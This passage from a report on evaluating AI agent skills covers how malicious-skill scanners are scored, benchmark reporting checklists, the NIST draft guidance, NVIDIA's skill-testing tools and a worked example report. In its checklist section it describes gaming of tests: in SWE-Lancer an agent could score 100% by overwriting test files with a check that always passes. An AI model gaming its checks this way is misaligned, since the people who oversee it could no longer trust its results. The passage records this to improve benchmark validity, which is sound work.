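This gives 95% for the 78 malicious skills and 85% for the 22 harmless ones, so the true miss rate could be as high as 5% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 15%. Hossain and colleagues make this point and warn that 22 harmless skills are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

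Two other results also cast doubt on the perfect score. The paper's comparison table gives the scanner a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.96. With 78 correct alarms, that means about three false ones, not zero. In a separate comparison of four language models as the judge, detection rates ranged from 35% to 95%, so the result depends heavily on the model, and none of the four matched the perfect score.

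The harmless skills were probably also easy to recognise. Skills with no security issue averaged 0.14 out of 3 for irreversible actions and 0.05 for how widely harm could spread, which suggests most of them only read information. A harder control would be a skill that does risky things, such as controlling the user's desktop, for a legitimate purpose. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that such a skill has much in common with a malicious one.

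#### When malicious skills are rare

Malicious skills made up 78% of the test set, but they are probably much rarer in a marketplace. If so, a larger share of a scanner's alarms would be false there. Suppose 2% of 1,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag 19 malicious skills and 49 harmless ones.

| | Skills | Flagged | Not flagged |
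|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Harmless | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 | 932 |

Only 19 of the 68 alarms are correct, a precision of 28%. On a test set with 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills, the same scanner should raise about 74 correct alarms and one false alarm, a precision of 99%. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use unless malicious skills are about equally common in both.

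The scanner in this example would still be useful, because only about 0.1% of unflagged skills would be malicious, compared with 2% of all skills. But a marketplace that automatically removed every flagged skill would remove 49 harmless ones along with the 19 malicious ones, so a person or a second test should check each flagged skill before removal.

The false-alarm rate matters most here, but it is also the most uncertain figure because it was measured on only 22 harmless samples. The *SkillVetBench* result does not rule out a rate of 15%. At that rate, a scanner that catches all 20 malicious skills also raises 147 false alarms, so only 12% of its alarms are correct.

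By the same formula, a scanner would have to check about 380 harmless skills without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. Harmless skills are easy to find in public collections, but someone has to confirm that each one is harmless. The samples should also come from the marketplace where the scanner will be used and include its riskier-looking tools, because a low false-alarm rate on simple skills may not hold for those tools.

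## What a report of an agent evaluation should contain

Most readers of a published result cannot rerun the test, so they depend on the report to judge whether the comparison was fair. Researchers have published three checklists for such reports, one for benchmarks, one for studies of skills and tools, and one for security agents.

### Three checklists

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on their own experience and on problems in widely used benchmarks. The current version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 43 items. Ten cover task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Twenty cover outcome validity, meaning that the verifier passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. The other 13 cover reporting.

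Two of the benchmarks they assessed show why task validity matters. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the test files with a check that always passes. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, lowering one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

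Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks against 13 reporting items, including statistical uncertainty, a non-AI baseline such as human experts, and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. None of the benchmarks met all 13. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, reported statistical uncertainty but not a trivial agent's score. SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, τ-bench and WebArena reported neither.

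Each item is worth one point, so a benchmark can have a high total and still miss an important item. *MultiVerse* met 28 of 33 applicable items, the most of the six benchmarks Yang and colleagues assessed, but a reader needs to know which five it missed.

Zhang's ten-item checklist covers the comparison rather than the benchmark. It includes the number of runs per task, how the researchers paired them, and the counts of gains and regressions. If the agent can choose whether to open a skill, the report should state how often it did and give separate results for the tasks where it did and didn't. Claims about efficiency should include the cost of building a skill library and the number of tasks that share it. A skill that cost $500 to develop adds $5 per task over 100 tasks, but only 5 cents per task over 10,000.

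Dhakal and colleagues list six items for reports on security agents, including a plain-agent baseline with the same model. This table compares the main requirements in the three lists.

| What to report | Benchmark checklist | Skill checklist | Security list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the tasks and verifier work | Yes | No | No |
| Score of a do-nothing agent | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison | Humans or another non-AI baseline | What the agent sees in each arm | Plain agent with the same model |
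| Exact model, settings and date | No | No | Yes |
| Variation | Statistical uncertainty | Variation between runs | Variation between runs |
| Gains and regressions | No | Yes | No |
| How often the agent opened the skill | No | Yes | No |
| Cost | No | Tokens, calls and delay in each arm | Time, tokens, tool calls, budget, and cost of successes and failures |
| Excluded tasks and repairs | Known flaws and their effects | No | Yes |
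| Records of individual runs | No | No | Yes |

All three lists cover variation in some form, but none requires a placebo or disclosure of who wrote the skill, the tasks and the scoring rules, although authorship can strongly affect the result.

The security list separates the cost of successes from the cost of failures because the two can differ widely. With GPT-5.5, a successful attempt by plain Codex cost $0.44 on average and a failed one cost $3.47, so a prompt that made the agent give up sooner could lower the average cost without making any success cheaper. Dhakal and colleagues also published a table of all 1,456 attempts, so readers can count gains and regressions themselves.

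### Guidance from government bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the practices are voluntary and cover three stages, which are choosing what to measure, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that evaluators should begin by documenting what they want to measure, and that automated benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with checkable results.

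NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was implemented. It suggests reading transcripts, closing loopholes and stating clearly what agents may do. In a test of a skill, the researcher should look for cheating in both arms.

An international network of government AI institutes published its own best-practice document in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). It covers the choice of evaluations, the protocol, debugging, and elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance. Elicitation matters for baselines too, because a skill will look more useful than it is if the researcher spends weeks improving it but leaves the plain agent badly configured.

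The UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, contributed to the benchmark checklist through four of its co-authors.

### Five parts of a stated effect

Clinical trials have a stricter standard for stating an effect. ICH E9(R1), an addendum to international guidance on trial statistics, requires researchers to specify five attributes of any effect they plan to estimate. Zhang applies the same structure to agents. The examples here are invented.

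| Attribute | In a drug trial | In a test of a security skill |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with high blood pressure | Requests to review small web applications |
| Treatment | The new drug, compared with the usual one | The skill installed, compared with the same agent without it |
| Outcome | Blood pressure after 12 weeks | Whether the agent finds the planted flaw |
| Handling of intervening events | What to do about patients who stop taking the drug | What to do about timeouts and unopened skills |
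| Summary | Difference between the group averages | Difference between the pass rates |

Zhang's examples of intervening events include the agent never looking for a skill, finding one without loading it, or loading it and ignoring it. Servers can also fail, and agents can run out of steps or tokens.

An evaluation of whether to install a skill should keep the runs in which the agent never opens it, because users who install the skill will have such runs too. Dropping those runs would not show how useful the skill's content is either. To measure that, the researcher can add an arm in which the agent must open the skill.

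Timeouts can change the conclusion entirely. Suppose each arm has 100 runs:

| | Passed | Failed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the skill | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| With the skill | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs both with and without a skill, but times out on 5 runs without it and 20 with it. If timeouts count as failures, both pass rates are 60% and the lift is zero. If the researcher excludes timeouts, the pass rates are 60 of 95 (63%) without the skill and 60 of 80 (75%) with it, an apparent lift of 12 percentage points even though the skill made the agent slower. Timeouts should count as failures whenever the user would face a similar time limit.

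The researcher can rerun a task after an unrelated server failure, but if the skill's own script crashes the sandbox, the crash should count against the skill. The number of exclusions also matters. Zhang reports that the SkillApt study dropped pairs in which either run had an infrastructure failure, leaving 111 of 113 pairs. Two missing pairs could change a pass rate by only about 2 percentage points.

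### How developers test skills before release

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES, NVIDIA's system for testing skills in stages. A program checks the skill's folder against about 50 rules, such as whether the description has a suitable length. A language model can also rate the clarity of the instructions. The structural checks take little enough computing to run after every change. Live tests, in which an agent attempts tasks with and without the skill, are mainly for release candidates, high-risk skills and changes that a reviewer wants to examine.

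Of 145 skills from company and public collections, 94.5% passed the default structural gate, which requires a score of 70 out of 100. This pass rate alone is not evidence that the skills help anyone. The gate is also a lenient check of the documents themselves, since 97.9% of the skills had no section on limitations.

Across the 62 skills that had both a structural score and a measured skill lift, the correlation between the two was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.23. The correlation between the language model's ratings and skill lift was −0.03. These results are good evidence against a strong relationship, though a weak one remains possible.

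The live tests produced 947 scored pairs of runs, covering 58 skills and four harnesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.533 without the skill to 0.746 with it. But this score averages six measures, some of which reward use of the skill. For example, one checks whether the agent read the expected SKILL.md file, which is impossible when the skill is absent.

Kevin and colleagues also report an "outcome-only" lift of 0.180, the average of two measures called accuracy and goal accuracy. Accuracy still has a similar problem, because one of its five yes-or-no questions is whether the agent identified the correct skill. That question is worth 0.2 and accuracy rose by 0.143, so the question could account for the entire rise.

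Goal accuracy, which measures whether the agent achieved the stated goal, is more informative. It rose from 0.472 to 0.689, which is the best evidence in the study that the skills helped with the work itself. However, the grades mostly come from a language model, and the researchers have not measured how well it agrees with people on these runs.

The average also excludes any pair in which either run lacked a score. The researchers' records do not separate timeouts from other causes of missing scores, so the study gives no timeout rate. In at least one case, the runs with the skill produced no scores while the baseline finished. If scores were missing more often for runs with skills than for runs without them, the reported lift is too high.

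ACES builds a useful baseline by removing only the skill under test and keeping any other skills in the workspace available in both arms. The baseline agent therefore still has to decide which skills to open, and the lift measures what the new skill adds to an existing collection.

A security check should cover more than the final answer, as one of the researchers' examples shows. A public skill for preparing agent transcripts scored 89 out of 100 in the static review. In a single paired test, its script left a planted fake access key in an intermediate file, and the agent removed the key only from the final file. Both arms had perfect accuracy scores, and only a check of the intermediate files caught the leak.

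#### NVIDIA's results for its own skills

NVIDIA's open-source tool SkillEvaluator is based on the same method (NVIDIA, 2026). In an August 2026 post, NVIDIA published results for more than 300 of its own skills, covering over 30 products and two harnesses. The post's AI-generated summary gives an average lift of 31 points, or 39 points without security. If the five scored dimensions have equal weight, these figures imply that the security score hardly changed. Agents may already have scored close to the maximum on security without the skills.

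NVIDIA has an interest in these results because it wrote the skills, built the evaluator, and benefits when agents use its products. SkillEvaluator can also generate the test tasks from the skill, which makes the tasks likely to fit the skill well. The average includes discoverability, so it shares some problems with the ACES composite. Because the tool is open source, other people can test the skills on their own tasks, which would provide stronger evidence.

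#### Assessment without running the skill

In *SkillCT*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a way to assess a new skill using fewer resources. They first scored 4,098 public skills on nine dimensions, including structure, efficiency and how consistently different models respond to them. For a new skill, a program calculates three of the scores directly from the text. It estimates the other six by averaging the scores of the eight scored skills with the most similar wording.

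To test these estimates, Sun and colleagues hid the scores of 820 skills and predicted them. The predictions correlated with the full assessment at 0.67 for how well a skill handles requests outside its scope, but only at 0.29 for efficiency and 0.25 for consistency across models. The method can therefore help sort a large collection, find badly structured documents, and decide which skills to examine first.

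It can't replace runs with and without the skill, because none of the nine dimensions measures skill lift. It would also have trouble detecting small but serious errors. If someone copied a good skill but made one command wrong, the wording would be almost the same, and so would the estimates.

Sun and colleagues found that revising skills to raise their SkillCT scores increased task success from 89.6% to 96.0%, averaged over two models. This suggests that the scores can guide editing, but the comparison lacks a no-skill baseline.

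### A model report

The report below describes a skill that helps an agent find injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands into a program's input. The skill and all names and numbers are invented.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Installing the skill helps the agent find injection flaws in small Python web applications. |
| Smallest useful gain | 5 pp, chosen before the test. |
| Arms | No skill; the skill; a one-sentence reminder to look for injection flaws; a repeat of the no-skill arm. |
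| Tasks | 160 applications with one planted flaw and 40 harmless ones. Their author had not seen the skill. |
| Outcome | For flawed code, the agent names the right function and type of flaw. For harmless code, it reports no flaw. |
| Versions | Model Alder 3.1, harness Workbench 2.4, skill version 1.2; default settings; 2–4 November 2026. |
| Runs | One per task in each arm, 800 in total, in random order and fresh sandboxes. |
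| Do-nothing agent | 0 of 160 flaws found; 40 of 40 harmless samples passed. |
| Baseline | 96 of 160 flaws found (60.0%). The repeat found 97, with different results on 25 tasks. |
| With the skill | 116 of 160 flaws found (72.5%): 28 gains and 8 regressions. |
| Lift | 12.5 pp, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 19.6. |
| With the reminder | 100 of 160 flaws found (62.5%). The skill's lead over the reminder is 10.0 pp, with an interval from 2.6 to 17.4. |
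| False alarms | 6 of 40 without the skill and 9 of 40 with it, a rise of 7.5 pp with an interval from −5.3 to 20.3. |
| Use of the skill | The agent opened it on 131 of the 160 flawed applications. The results include all 160. |
| Cost | $0.42 per run without the skill, $0.43 with the reminder and $0.51 with the skill; $356 in total. |
| Timeouts | On flawed code, 4 without the skill and 7 with it, all counted as failures. |
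| Exclusions | Two tasks with faulty reference answers, removed before any runs. Three runs crashed before the agent's first step and were repeated under a rule fixed in advance. |

The results support the conclusion that, with this model and harness, the skill helped the agent find more planted flaws on tasks of this kind. The gain was probably larger than a simple reminder would produce, and its interval lies just above the smallest useful gain.

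The test does not show that the skill is safe to use without checking its findings. With only 40 harmless samples, the false-alarm rate might have stayed the same or risen by 20 percentage points. The results also do not establish a benefit for other programming languages, larger applications or newer models. A company that wanted to advertise the skill as reducing wasted work would first have to test it on more samples of harmless code.

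### When a full report costs too much

A developer may object that such a report takes too much time and money. The objection has some force. Kevin and colleagues note that the number of runs is the product of the numbers of skills, agents, tasks and attempts, doubled for the two conditions. A company with 100 skills, four agents, five tasks per skill and three attempts would need

100 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 12,000 runs

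At $0.50 per run, that is $6,000, and the company would have to pay again when it changed models.

However, as Zhang points out, researchers can report most of the checklist from runs they already perform. Recording versions, exclusions and regressions takes a few minutes if the developer saves the results as they come in. The extra arms are the expensive part of the model report. Without the reminder and the repeated baseline, the cost would fall from $356 to $186.

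A small team could start with 30 tasks, each run once with the skill and once without it. At the prices above, this costs about $28. A minimum report would then contain:

1. The claim, the source of the tasks, and who wrote the skill and the scoring rules.
2. The exact model, harness and skill versions, with the date.
3. Both pass rates, the gains and regressions, and an interval for the lift.
4. The number of timeouts, exclusions and runs in which the agent never opened the skill.
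5. The average cost in each arm.
6. For a security skill, separate results on harmless samples or runs without an attack.

The developer should also run a do-nothing agent, which costs almost nothing, and read some of the transcripts.

This version can detect only large effects. Eight gains and one regression in 30 tasks give a lift of 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 41. That is reasonable evidence that the skill helps, though the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Three gains and two regressions give a lift of 3 points, with an interval from about −11 to 18. The developer should then report the test as inconclusive and run more tasks before recommending the skill.
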